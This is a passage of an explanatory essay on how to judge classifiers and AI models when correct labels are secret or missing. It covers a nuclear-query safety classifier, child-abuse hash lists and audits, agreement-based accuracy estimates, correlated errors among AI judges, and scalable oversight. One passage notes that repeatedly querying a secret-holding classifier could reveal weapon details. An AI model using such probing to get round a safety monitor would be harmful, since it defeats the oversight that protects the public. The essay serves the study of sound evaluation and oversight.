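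A second step like this can make unreliable flags useful. If it cleared 99 per cent of false flags and kept 95 per cent of true ones, the 37,000 false flags in the top row of the table would fall to 370, and 90 of the 95 true flags would remain. About one in five of the remaining flags would be right, and a small team could read them all. The real figures for Anthropic's system are not public.

NNSA confirmed the labels on the synthetic test prompts, but Anthropic decided which real conversations were benign. That is reasonable for discussions of the news, which staff can recognise without knowing physics. But if a user asked detailed questions about how a metal behaves under pressure, Anthropic's staff might be unable to tell a student from someone designing a weapon, and they could not freely send a private conversation to NNSA to find out.

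Reviewing flags also reveals only false positives, because a harmful conversation that the classifier misses is never flagged. Anthropic offers one piece of evidence about such misses. Some of its red-teamers, who did not know that the classifier was running, sent deliberately concerning prompts to Claude as part of routine testing, and the classifier flagged them. This test is fairer than the synthetic one because the red-teamers did not write their prompts for this classifier. But the announcement does not give the number of prompts, and it is unclear how closely they resembled questions from someone who knows nuclear physics.

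### Can a classifier work without the secrets?

A sceptic could argue that the project misses the most important cases. If NNSA withholds its most sensitive knowledge, the classifier may catch a clumsy amateur but miss an expert whose innocent-looking question touches on a real secret.

One reply is that public information can be dangerous too. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public sources. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A classifier that recognised someone assembling such a design could be valuable even if it contained no secrets. An overseer can also judge some warning signs without knowing the physics, because they concern what a person is trying to do.

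If a classifier did contain the secrets, someone could send it many versions of a design and learn from its verdicts which details were right. NNSA therefore has a good reason to withhold information, even from a partner it trusts. The reply is less reassuring about well-funded groups with trained physicists, who would need little help with what is already public.

Phillips's case also shows why outsiders cannot easily improve the test. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if they have never seen a government document. The most informative test prompts are close to the line between harmless and dangerous, and a university researcher who wrote good ones might break the law by publishing them. An examiner who has a security clearance but works for neither NNSA nor Anthropic could write such prompts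 and report only how many the classifier missed.

Other companies may come to rely on the same source. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* says it will publish material only after careful expert review, because such publications could help someone cause harm. If several companies used the same list of indicators, their classifiers would all share its gaps.

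### What happens if the labeller leaves?

The arrangement also depends on good relations between the company and the government. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not test the model for nuclear risks itself. NNSA did the testing and shared "only high-level metrics and guidance", and Anthropic did not publish the results.

That February the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to operate weapons without human involvement. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential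 implications for NNSA*, 2026).

Anthropic's federal work had resumed by the autumn. Its *Partnerships* lists two announcements from October 2026: an expanded agreement with the General Services Administration, and a $150 million commitment to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science. It is unclear whether NNSA still confirms the classifier's labels. Anthropic's September system card covers chemical and biological tests but has no section on nuclear ones.

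A classifier keeps running after its labeller leaves, and its output would not show that the labeller had gone. But the old labels gradually cover less of what matters as users find new ways to ask things and models learn to answer more. A hospital that loses its radiologist can hire another, whereas Anthropic has no obvious place to get another expert judgement on nuclear secrets.

### Matching files against a list nobody may look at

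Online platforms face a similar difficulty with images of child sexual abuse. They want to find known images when someone uploads them again, but they cannot lawfully collect such images to build or check their own list. Instead they use hashes, which are strings of characters that software computes from files. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* explains that comparing two hashes can show whether two files match. The platform computes the hash of each upload and looks for it on a list, which makes this a very simple classifier with two categories, "on the list" and "not on the list".

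*Outside Looking In* (2022), a study of moderation on encrypted services, distinguishes two main types of hash. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, so changing a single pixel defeats it. A perceptual hash also matches files that are similar enough, such as a resized copy, but it can occasionally match a harmless picture by accident. If that happened once in ten million pictures, a platform that checked a billion uploads would get 100 false matches, even if every file on the list belonged there.

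Two of the main lists come from charities. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States maintains one that companies share, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain compiles another. According to the IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*, IWF staff verify each image and grade it by internationally recognised standards, and NCMEC's platform now distributes the IWF's hashes too.

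The platforms depend on these bodies for more than the original judgement. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* points out that a database cannot automatically translate one video hash format into another. A company that adopts a new format therefore needs someone with lawful access to the videos to compute the new hashes.

### How an outsider audited the American list

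Outside moderators have audited NCMEC's list despite its secrecy. In July 2023 NCMEC hired Concentrix, a company that moderates content for other businesses, and its moderators spent three months at an NCMEC office examining 538,922 files (325,885 videos and 213,037 images). Concentrix and Webhelp, a firm that merged with it, carried out separate double reviews. They found that 99.99 per cent of the files belonged on the list, according to NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*. Allowing for rounding, that leaves about 27 to 81 files that did not.

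The audit provides much stronger evidence than the nuclear test, because outsiders examined a very large number of the actual cases. A platform that gets an exact match can be very confident that NCMEC had not listed an innocent photograph by mistake. The audit did not measure how often perceptual hashes match the wrong picture, or how much illegal material is missing from the list.

The auditors also used NCMEC's own review system and protocols. The site director reported that NCMEC did not intervene in the auditors' decisions, so they could catch a reviewer's mistake. But if a protocol defined a category incorrectly, two careful reviewers following it would make the same error.

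### The Wikipedia page that Britain blocked

One such dispute arose in December 2008. The IWF also keeps a list of web addresses, and most large British internet providers blocked the pages on it. It added a Wikipedia article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German rock band Scorpions, after judging that the picture on the original cover was potentially illegal. Many people in Britain could no longer open the article. The providers' filters also sent Wikipedia traffic through a few shared addresses, so the site could not easily tell British users apart, and many of them could not edit any page.

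The IWF reversed its decision after four days. It still considered the picture potentially illegal, but cited its age and wide availability. The disagreement was about whether the page should be on a blocking list, not about what the picture showed. A second reviewer with the same guidelines might well have confirmed the original label.

The public noticed because the page was on one of the world's most popular websites and thousands of editors suddenly had trouble. A mistaken block on an obscure page could last for years, especially if the provider shows an ordinary error message. Telling users that a filter has blocked a page and letting them appeal allows them to find some of the list's errors, even if they never see the list.

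### Proving that everyone uses the audited list

An audit is of little use if a platform can later receive a different list. A government might, for example, press the keeper to add political images. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) proposes using a Merkle tree to expose such changes. The keeper computes a hash of every file, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single hash, the root, remains. Adding, removing or altering even one file changes the root. The keeper publishes the root, and the matching software works only with a list that produces it.

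The root proves that a list is unchanged without revealing its contents, but someone must still check that the files belong on it. The proposal includes an audit by a third party. There are legal barriers to this, which according to the proposal should be fairly easy to overcome. If the auditor published the root of the list it had examined, each platform could check that it was using the same list. The keeper adds files regularly, so the auditor would have to return, but only to examine the additions.

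*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) extends the idea to lists on people's devices. A device can compare a file with an encrypted list without revealing the file to the list's keeper or the list to the device's owner. Auditors with special privileges can rebuild and check the whole list.

Generative AI has created a harder case, because testing whether a model will produce illegal images can create new ones. Making such an image is a crime in Britain, even for a tester who works for a child-protection charity. In November 2025 the British government proposed amending its Crime and Policing Bill to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests. Companies outside the scheme would still have to rely on the authorised testers' results.

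## How can accuracy be estimated when nobody has the right answers?

NNSA's experts knew the right labels for the nuclear test prompts, even though few outsiders could check them, but sometimes nobody knows the right labels. Suppose the food-safety official has 1,000 photographs of mushrooms that nobody picked, so no laboratory can sequence their DNA. Three mycologists label them all, and she doesn't know how accurate any of them is. She can still count how often each pair gives the same label, and under certain conditions those counts are enough to work out how often each mycologist is right.

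### How agreement reveals accuracy

Say mycologist i is right with probability pᵢ, whether the mushroom is deadly or edible. Assume too that the mycologists' mistakes are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more or less likely. With only two labels, two mycologists agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate is therefore:

a = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

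which rearranges to:

2a − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

If a mycologist is right with probability p, then 2p − 1 is their advantage over a coin toss, the same quantity that shrinks at each link in a chain of deference. The agreement rate between two mycologists gives one equation with two unknowns, their accuracies, so many solutions are possible. If they agree on 78 per cent of photographs, one might be right 90 per cent of the time and the other 85 per cent, or both might be right about 87 per cent of the time. A third mycologist adds one unknown but two equations, one for each new pair, which makes the problem solvable.

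Suppose the first and second mycologists agree on 78 per cent of the photographs, the first and third on 74 per cent, and the second and third on 71 per cent. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are their advantages over a coin toss, then:

x₁x₂ = 0.56, x₁x₃ = 0.48, x₂x₃ = 0.42

The official can now work out how accurate each expert is without being able to identify the mushrooms. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives x₁² = 0.64, so x₁ = 0.8 and the first mycologist is right 90 per cent of the time. Then x₂ = 0.7 and x₃ = 0.6, so the second and third are right 85 and 80 per cent of the time.

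The equations have a second solution, in which the mycologists are right only 10, 15 and 20 per cent of the time, because people who nearly always swap the two labels agree with one another just as often as people who nearly always get them right. The official therefore has to assume that her mycologists do better than chance. Luck also affects the counts, so with 1,000 photographs the estimate of the first mycologist's accuracy could easily be off by three percentage points.

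### The method of Dawid and Skene

Few labellers make both kinds of mistake equally often. A cautious mycologist may call every doubtful mushroom deadly, and so rarely miss a deadly one but often mislabel an edible one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a more general method that allows for this. It handles any number of categories and gives each labeller a separate table of error rates. Dawid and Skene had medical records in mind, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true answer may be unavailable.

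The difficulty is circular. If the official knew the right labels, she could fill in each mycologist's table by counting, and if she knew the tables, she could work out which labels were probably right. The method starts with a guess and goes back and forth:

1. For each photograph, treat the share of votes as a probability. If two of three mycologists wrote "deadly", the probability that it is deadly starts at two-thirds.
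2. Use these probabilities to estimate each mycologist's table. To find how often she calls deadly mushrooms edible, add up the probabilities of "deadly" for the photographs she labelled "edible", and divide by the total for all the photographs. The average of the probabilities also gives an estimate of the share of mushrooms that are deadly.
3. Use the tables and that share to recalculate the probability for each photograph, so that votes from reliable mycologists count for more.
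4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the first mycologist says a photographed mushroom is deadly, the other two say it is edible, and deadly and edible mushrooms are equally common. If the three are right 90, 85 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively, the odds that it is deadly are 9 × (0.15 / 0.85) × (0.20 / 0.80), or about 0.4 to 1, a probability of 28 per cent. If the first mycologist were right 97 per cent of the time, the probability would be 59 per cent, and her vote would outweigh the other two. A simple majority vote would give the answer "edible" in both cases.

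Dawid and Skene called the procedure a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that make the observed labels most probable. Later researchers found faster methods. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proves that, if the classifiers are independent, its estimates approach the true accuracies as the number of cases grows. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) also uses logical constraints between labels. For example, if one classifier labels an animal a bird and another labels it a fish, at least one of them is wrong. On four real datasets, the paper's estimates came within a few per cent of the true accuracy without any correct labels.

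### When labellers share a mistake

These methods can fail badly if the labellers' errors are correlated, meaning that several labellers get the same cases wrong for the same reason. Suppose the three mycologists learned from the same field guide, which wrongly lists a deadly webcap as edible, and a tenth of the photographs show this species. All three call every one of these mushrooms edible, but they label the other photographs as accurately as before.

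| | Accuracy without the shared mistake | Accuracy with it | Estimate from agreement with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mycologist | 90% | 81% | 91% |
| Second mycologist | 85% | 76.5% | 87% |
| Third mycologist | 80% | 72% | 82% |

The labels have got worse, but the accuracy estimates have risen because the mycologists now agree more often. Dawid and Skene's method would not detect the decline either, since it cannot distinguish three votes of "edible" for a poisonous webcap from three for a field mushroom.

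A fourth mycologist makes a partial check possible, though it works worst when the mistake is most widespread. Four labellers have six agreement rates but only four accuracies, and if their errors are independent, x₁x₂ × x₃x₄ must equal x₁x₃ × x₂x₄. Suppose the fourth correctly labels 75 per cent of the photographs that don't show a webcap. If only the first two mycologists had used the faulty guide, and the other two were as accurate on webcaps as on everything else, the two products would be 0.18 and 0.10, which would reveal the problem. But if all four had used it, the products would be 0.223 and 0.221, which are far too close to tell apart with 1,000 photographs.

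Better algebra cannot solve this. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that the correlation between two classifiers' errors is a separate unknown, which their error rates do not determine. With three labellers there would be six unknowns and still only three equations.

Errors can also be correlated without a common teacher, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose three mycologists are always right about sharp photographs and right 60 per cent of the time about blurred ones, and half the photographs are blurred. Each is right 80 per cent of the time overall, but the agreement formula gives 86 per cent. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends Dawid and Skene's method by estimating each item's difficulty. This helps with blurred photographs but not with the webcaps, which would not look difficult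 because nobody hesitates over them.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) examines what can be learned about the true share of positive items when language models sort items into two categories. It proves that, without assumptions about the models' errors, their answers are compatible with any share from 0 to 100 per cent. The answers might be unrelated to the truth, in which case they would be the same whatever the share was. Adding more models or questions cannot rule this out.

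Outside information about accuracy can. Suppose tests on specimens with known DNA show that the mushroom app detects at least a share d of deadly mushrooms and correctly clears at least a share s of edible ones. If it flags a share w of new photographs, the share of deadly mushrooms among them, θ, must satisfy:

(w + s − 1) / s ≤ θ ≤ w / d

For w = 0.135, d = 0.85 and s = 0.90, between 4 and 16 per cent of the mushrooms are deadly. The range is wide, but it holds however strongly the errors are correlated, provided the two minimum rates also apply to the new photographs.

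### How many opinions does a panel of AI models contain?

Developers often have several language models judge the same item and accept the majority's answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference standard was the most common answer among 100 people.

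A standard formula converts a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. Kohli measured 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding any number of models could not raise this above 2.6.

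The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Established ways of combining votes, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11 per cent of that gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for independent judges. Some of the 51 items may be open to more than one reading, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed, but in that case the models' unanimity also masks a real disagreement.

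Better models do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, although they came from different companies.

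Weaker models made different mistakes from the leading ones. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 per cent for the three leading models. On a second set of questions, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0. An overseer therefore cannot choose a panel by its independence alone, because a judge who makes different mistakes from the others may add little accuracy.

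Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share. This may take fewer cases than one would expect. A shared mistake that affected a tenth of all mushrooms would turn up in about ten of every 100 specimens a laboratory sequenced.

### When the experts agree with each other

Human experts can share mistakes too. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five language models label 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. Each message could have several of 72 possible labels, such as "grading" and "unit planning". The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of labels for a message by dividing the number of labels in both sets by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.52 among the people, but only 0.30 between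 the models and the people. The usual conclusion would be that the models did worse.

Liu and colleagues then asked another education researcher, who had not labelled any messages, to compare pairs of label sets without knowing who or what had produced them. Of the 855 comparisons, 515 were between a person's labels and a model's and ended in a preference for one of them. The researcher preferred the person's labels 265 times and the model's 250 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. The share of these comparisons in which the model's labels were preferred ranged from 37.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 58.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

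The three people had discussed borderline cases over three rounds of calibration and may have settled on the same narrow reading of some labels. When only one of two sets included the label for teaching English language skills, the outside researcher endorsed it 61 per cent of the time if a model had applied it and 30 per cent if a person had. For "tiered scaffolding", which depends on recognising that a teacher is adapting work to pupils' levels, the figures were 27 per cent for models and 86 per cent for people.

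These results depend on one person's judgement, and a different expert might have sided with the original three. Liu and colleagues accept this and claim only to have shown that agreement and quality can diverge. Even so, anyone who saw only the 0.30 and the 0.52 would have had no reason to suspect a divergence.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to judge cases that have no answer key. Software can split a language model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each of which should respond to one concept, such as mathematics or misspelled words. Other language models then explain the features and score the explanations. Three experts sorted 16,384 features into five categories, one for features with good explanations and four for different kinds of failure. Each expert assigned a final category to roughly 90 features by hand in about two hours, and a classifier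 extended those judgements to the rest.

To create a reference standard, one of the researchers spent about eight hours labelling 233 features with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, without seeing the experts' labels. Kim and colleagues scored everyone against these labels by average F1 across the five categories. The three experts scored 0.40, 0.37 and 0.41, hardly better than the 0.36 of a simple rule that used only the automatic scores. Together, the experts scored 0.62.

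Most of the gain from pooling came from replacing the classifier's guesses with human labels, rather than from combining the experts' judgements. This was possible because at least one expert had labelled each of the 233 features by hand. Across the three experts' results, the replacement produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority voting produced a net gain of nine. The experts' hand labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the labels that their classifiers had extended scored below 0.30. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "correct" here means only that a label matched one researcher's reading.

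### When the reference standard is uncertain

If experts split three to two on a case, the majority's label becomes the "correct" one, even though a different five experts might have chosen the other label. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate how this affects scores. The probability that another expert with similar training will match the majority's label equals the share of experts who choose it. On cases that split three to two, that expert can expect to score about 60 per cent, and has only about one chance in 60,000 of scoring 80 or more on 100 cases. If nine in ten experts agree, the chance of scoring 80 or more rises to 99 per cent.

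Tossing a coin gives the right answer about 50 per cent of the time, on clear and contested cases alike. An expert who scores about 90 per cent on clear cases and 60 per cent on contested ones therefore beats chance by 40 percentage points on the clear cases but only 10 on the contested ones. As a result, a test with many contested cases will make a poor classifier look nearly as good as the expert.

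Elangovan and colleagues looked for this effect in 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the reference standard, and the researchers scored three other radiologists and several AI models against it. On the task of spotting support devices, such as tubes, the other radiologists had an F1 score of 0.72 and the model Gemini 3 had 0.75 where the five had split three to two. Where the five were unanimous, the other radiologists had 0.98 and Gemini 3 had 0.76.

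For enlarged hearts, the radiologists and Gemini 3 scored almost the same over all the X-rays (0.68 and 0.66), but on the unanimous cases the radiologists scored 0.70 and the model 0.35. That gap is less reliable than it looks, because only six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart. The result for support devices is much more reliable, because about 158 of the unanimous X-rays were positive.

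A second test, on about 200,000 German mammograms, provides little evidence about doctors' accuracy. No extra doctor had read the images, so the researchers scored the doctors by picking one of the labels used to create the reference standard and comparing it with that standard. This score was bound to be perfect wherever the original doctors agreed.

Elangovan and colleagues advise anyone who sees an overall score below about 80 per cent to ask for results broken down by how much the experts agreed. The food-safety official could easily do this if several mycologists had labelled each photograph, but with only one label per photograph, nobody can tell which cases are contested. Agreement also counts as a sign of certainty in this breakdown, yet the webcaps from the faulty field guide would all be among the unanimous cases.

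### Asking specialists what a case is not

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* estimates accuracy from the answers that specialists rule out. Each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, one of the K specialists, chosen at random, says whether the answer lies in their field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" rules out a random one of the K − 1 wrong answers.

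Suppose a model's accuracy is A. It can pick the ruled-out option only when it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A. If it is wrong, it has picked one of K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the one the specialist ruled out is 1 / (K − 1). The rate r at which the model picks ruled-out options is therefore (1 − A) / (K − 1), which gives:

A = 1 − (K − 1)r

If each question has four options and the model picks the ruled-out one 8 per cent of the time, we can calculate its accuracy as 1 − 3 × 0.08, or 76 per cent, without knowing any of the right answers.

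A ruled-out option gives less information than a right answer, so the official would need more ruled-out options to get an equally precise estimate. Matching the precision of n right answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2) / A) ruled-out options, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the classifier's accuracy. In this example, that is about 363 for every 100 right answers. With 1,000 ruled-out options, the estimate of 76 per cent would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

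The specialist must be chosen at random. If specialists instead volunteered whichever option was easiest to exclude, they would tend to rule out absurd answers that no model would choose. The rate r might then fall to 2 per cent, and the formula would put the same model's accuracy at 94 per cent. The specialists must also be right. If each missed 5 per cent of the cases in their own field, regardless of the model's answer, the estimate would drop from 76 to about 73 per cent. Each question also needs a fixed list of options, exactly one of which is correct.

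The researchers tested the formula on standard multiple-choice exams. On medical licensing questions, 300 ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 92.7 per cent for a small GPT-5 model, the same as its score on the full answer key. On a general exam, the average estimate was 77.0 per cent and the model's score was 78.0 per cent, but the estimates from three runs had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining ruled-out options with some ordinary labels reduced this to 1.6 points. The method did worst on 496 Japanese financial reports, where the model had to choose among 16 industries and was usually wrong. Ruled-out options alone gave an estimate of 10.8 per cent there, compared with 19.4 per cent from ordinary labels.

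The researchers also used the estimates to improve AI systems. Programs that searched for ways to combine language models, guided only by ruled-out options, found combinations that beat hand-designed ones on three tests.

The researchers simulated the specialists in these experiments. They generated the ruled-out options from the known right answers, so every simulated specialist was infallible and chosen at random. The experiments confirm that the formula works when its assumptions hold, but they don't measure how often a real cardiologist wrongly says that a case has nothing to do with the heart.

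### Sandwiching

Another approach is to practise on questions that experts can answer, but without their help until the results are scored. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 under the name "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who score the result. In one of Cotra's examples, a group of people without medical training would try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. They could not consult a doctor or a medical book. Doctors would judge how well they had done only after the group was satisfied with the results.

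Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early, simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong, and another 100 without it. One group answered specialised exam questions, while the other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words and had five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story.

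| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than the model did alone and higher than they did without it. They learned, for instance, to ask about each option separately and to demand quotations they could look up in the story.

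Bowman and colleagues made the task easier than Cotra's version by using existing answer keys in place of experts and by showing participants the right answer after each question, which let them learn which tactics worked. They also left out the best of the five participants in each group, who did better alone than the model did.

The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. When the combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81 per cent of the time. Some participants accepted false claims that sounded plausible because they knew too little to challenge them. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reanalyses these data, treats confirmation bias as a challenge for this whole line of research.

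Researchers still use this design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-experts are people who want software but cannot fully specify it or check the result, and an expert evaluator supplies the standard for comparison. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that such oversight methods have made progress in limited scenarios, but that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

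Sandwiching can measure non-experts' oversight only where experts can judge the result. If the experts had all learned from the faulty field guide, they would mark non-experts correct for approving the deadly webcap. If no expert can answer a question, nobody can score the result, so researchers have to assume that a technique that worked on answerable questions will also work on this one. They could partly test that assumption with questions that experts once couldn't answer but that have since been settled, such as how to tell apart look-alike species that only DNA sequencing could separate.

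## What do experts' labels leave out?

Sandwiching and most tests of medical classifiers treat the experts' answers as correct. In 2019 a group of American radiologists began to doubt that assumption. Five AI tools had matched experts' labels well in the developers' tests, but disappointed the radiologists who tried them at their own hospital.

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed the hospital's evaluation from January to November 2019, sitting in on 31 meetings about AI tools and holding 22 formal interviews. Most of the 23 managers they studied also read scans daily or weekly. Unlike the food-safety official, these managers could compare the labels with their own way of working.

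### Five tools and their labels

The managers first looked at each tool's published score, which was usually an AUC ("area under the curve"). For the mushroom app, the AUC would be the probability that a randomly chosen deadly mushroom gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edible one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The brain-tumour tool was instead scored on how much its outline of a tumour overlaps with an expert's. Both scores measure only how well a tool matches its labels, so the managers also asked who had supplied the labels.

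| Tool's task | Developers' score | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline brain tumours on MRI scans | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | One of four experts drew each outline, and a neuroradiologist revised and approved it | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
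| Find cancer on mammograms | 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsies within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist |
| Classify lesions on breast ultrasound | 0.88, about 0.05 above experts | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist, with some biopsies and three-month follow-ups |
| Sort chest X-rays by urgency | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Four radiologists | Agreement of two senior chest radiologists |

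The developers' labellers had good credentials. The four chest radiologists, for instance, had 4 to 28 years of experience. For all five tools, the hospital used fewer readers or weaker evidence than the developers had. In the chest pilot, it also reclassified an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which affected how many patients moved up the queue.

Accounts differ on where the mammogram tool's labels came from. The 2021 paper lists biopsies, but Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, write that the developers used the verdicts of a panel of radiologists who saw only one mammogram per patient. Perhaps the labels came from biopsies and the panel's verdicts were the human scores that the tool beat. Either way, the panel lacked the earlier mammograms that radiologists normally use for comparison, and the profession regards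 failing to make that comparison as malpractice.

### What the pilots found

All five tools did worse in the pilots than the managers had expected. The brain-tumour tool's outlines included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. The bone-age tool often disagreed with the hospital's radiologists. The managers found many cases where the mammogram tool was wrong and many others where the radiologist was. The ultrasound tool also looked likely to slow doctors down, because they had to draw a box around each lesion in two views.

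Lebovitz and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the pilots, and a poor match with the hospital's labels could mean that the tool is bad, that it works better at the hospital where its developers tested it, or that those labels are wrong. Mistaking a scalp for a tumour is an obvious error even without a reference standard. The bone-age disagreements are harder to interpret. Radiologists estimate bone age by comparing the X-ray with an atlas of standard images, and hospitals use different atlases. One manager wondered whether the tool had learned a different standard from the one the staff had learned.

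The managers then examined their own labels and found problems there too. When they projected the neuroradiologist's outline of a tumour onto a screen, they saw patchy areas in the tumour's core, and they described different ways to draw the outline. The several standards for outlining a brain tumour give different results. One manager conceded that the outline met the hospital's protocol but suspected that the protocol was poor.

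The hospital still decided to pursue three of the tools. The managers thought that almost anything would improve on their current way of measuring brain tumours, and they hoped for a similar gain with bone age. The chest tool would only change the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so the managers could tolerate some false alarms. They were less sure about the two breast tools. It is a little odd that they accepted more uncertainty where they had no better standard for judging a tool. A biopsy can often settle whether a breast lump is cancer, but no further test could show whose bone-age estimate was right.

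### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the managers' trouble by distinguishing two aspects of knowledge, know-what and know-how, a distinction they trace to the philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Michael Polanyi. Know-what is the recorded verdict, such as "malignant", and know-how is the skill and routine an expert uses to reach and revise it. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow on a mammogram may look at last year's images, check the family history, ask a colleague or order an ultrasound. Her label contains only the verdict, so it would be the same if she had glanced at the image for ten seconds and guessed correctly.

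A classifier trained on such labels receives the image and the label, but not the steps the expert took to get from one to the other. The managers noticed this with the ultrasound tool, which worked from two cropped images and did not use clinical details they considered very important. Their profession, by contrast, judges radiologists largely on know-how. For example, a radiologist who missed a cancer can defend herself in court by showing that she followed the proper procedures.

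Some of what the labels left out was ordinary information from the patient's file, such as earlier mammograms and family history, which developers could give to both the labellers and the classifier. The sequence of steps is harder to capture, because a fixed collection of images can't show what another scan would have revealed. Labels also leave out the reasoning behind a trained eye's judgments. A radiologist may be unable to say what makes a shadow suspicious, but a classifier trained on thousands of her labels might still learn the pattern. Biederman and Shiffrar's work on chick sexing suggests that outsiders can sometimes put such a skill into words.

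Lebovitz and colleagues group most of this under know-how and call measures based only on know-what "inherently incomplete", which is too sweeping. If a biopsy shows cancer, a classifier that labelled the lump benign was wrong, regardless of how the radiologist reached her verdict. Know-how matters most when no biopsy or later outcome can settle the case, because then the only evidence that a label is right is the care that went into it.

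Recorded data can also misrepresent what experts do. Lebovitz and colleagues cite a study of sales staff who kept relying on their own know-how and used a new predictive tool only for show. The data from this use helped train the tool and made it look legitimate, and the company eventually laid off the entire sales team.

### What different reference standards rest on

Developers of medical AI can choose among several reference standards, which this table lists roughly from weakest to strongest:

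| Reference standard | What it rests on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, same image as the classifier | One person's judgement | That reader's slips and habits, and anything the image does not show |
| A panel, same image as the classifier | Several people's judgement | Mistakes they share, and anything the image does not show |
| A reader or panel with other scans, records and follow-up | Judgement informed by more evidence | Disease in patients who had no further tests |
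| Biopsy | A pathologist's examination of tissue | Disease in patients who had no biopsy, or in tissue the needle missed |
| Later outcome | What happened to the patient | Slow disease, and patients who never came back |

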